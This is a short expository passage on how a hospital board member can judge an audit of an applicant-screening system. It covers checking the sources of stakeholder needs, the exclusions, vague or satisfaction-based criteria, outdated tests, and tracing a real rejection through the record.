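Someone who has to judge the audit, such as a member of the hospital's board, can use the record to do so without repeating the work. They can start by checking who supplied the needs. If nearly all of them come from people with a hospital e-mail address, the auditor has probably audited only the recruiters' explanations. Needs that repeat the wording of a published catalogue, with no quotations, suggest that the auditor filled in the table without talking to stakeholders. Other warning signs are a single row for "applicants" and an interview count that doesn't show how many people declined.

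The board member should check the exclusions just as carefully. If the record lists none, the auditor probably never considered anyone beyond the obvious groups. Reasons such as "out of scope" or "not practical" don't show which condition the group failed. The board member should also be suspicious if the hospital has refused no needs and every criterion has passed, because a search that included rejected applicants would almost certainly have found something the hospital couldn't or wouldn't provide.

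Criteria that use words such as "appropriate", "meaningful" or "where possible" usually have no test behind them. Using a satisfaction score instead of a comprehension test is a more serious fault, because it can make a useless explanation look successful. If the dates show that the vendor has updated the software twice since the last comprehension test, the result is about a system that the hospital no longer uses.

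The board member can then pick three needs at random and ask to see the interview notes, complaint or law behind each. They can also take one real rejection from last month, remove the name, and look for that person's row, needs and criteria in the record. For the nurse with the misread diploma, this should take a few minutes. If the search leads only to a row called "affected parties" and the word "fairness", the auditor needs to go back to the interviews.
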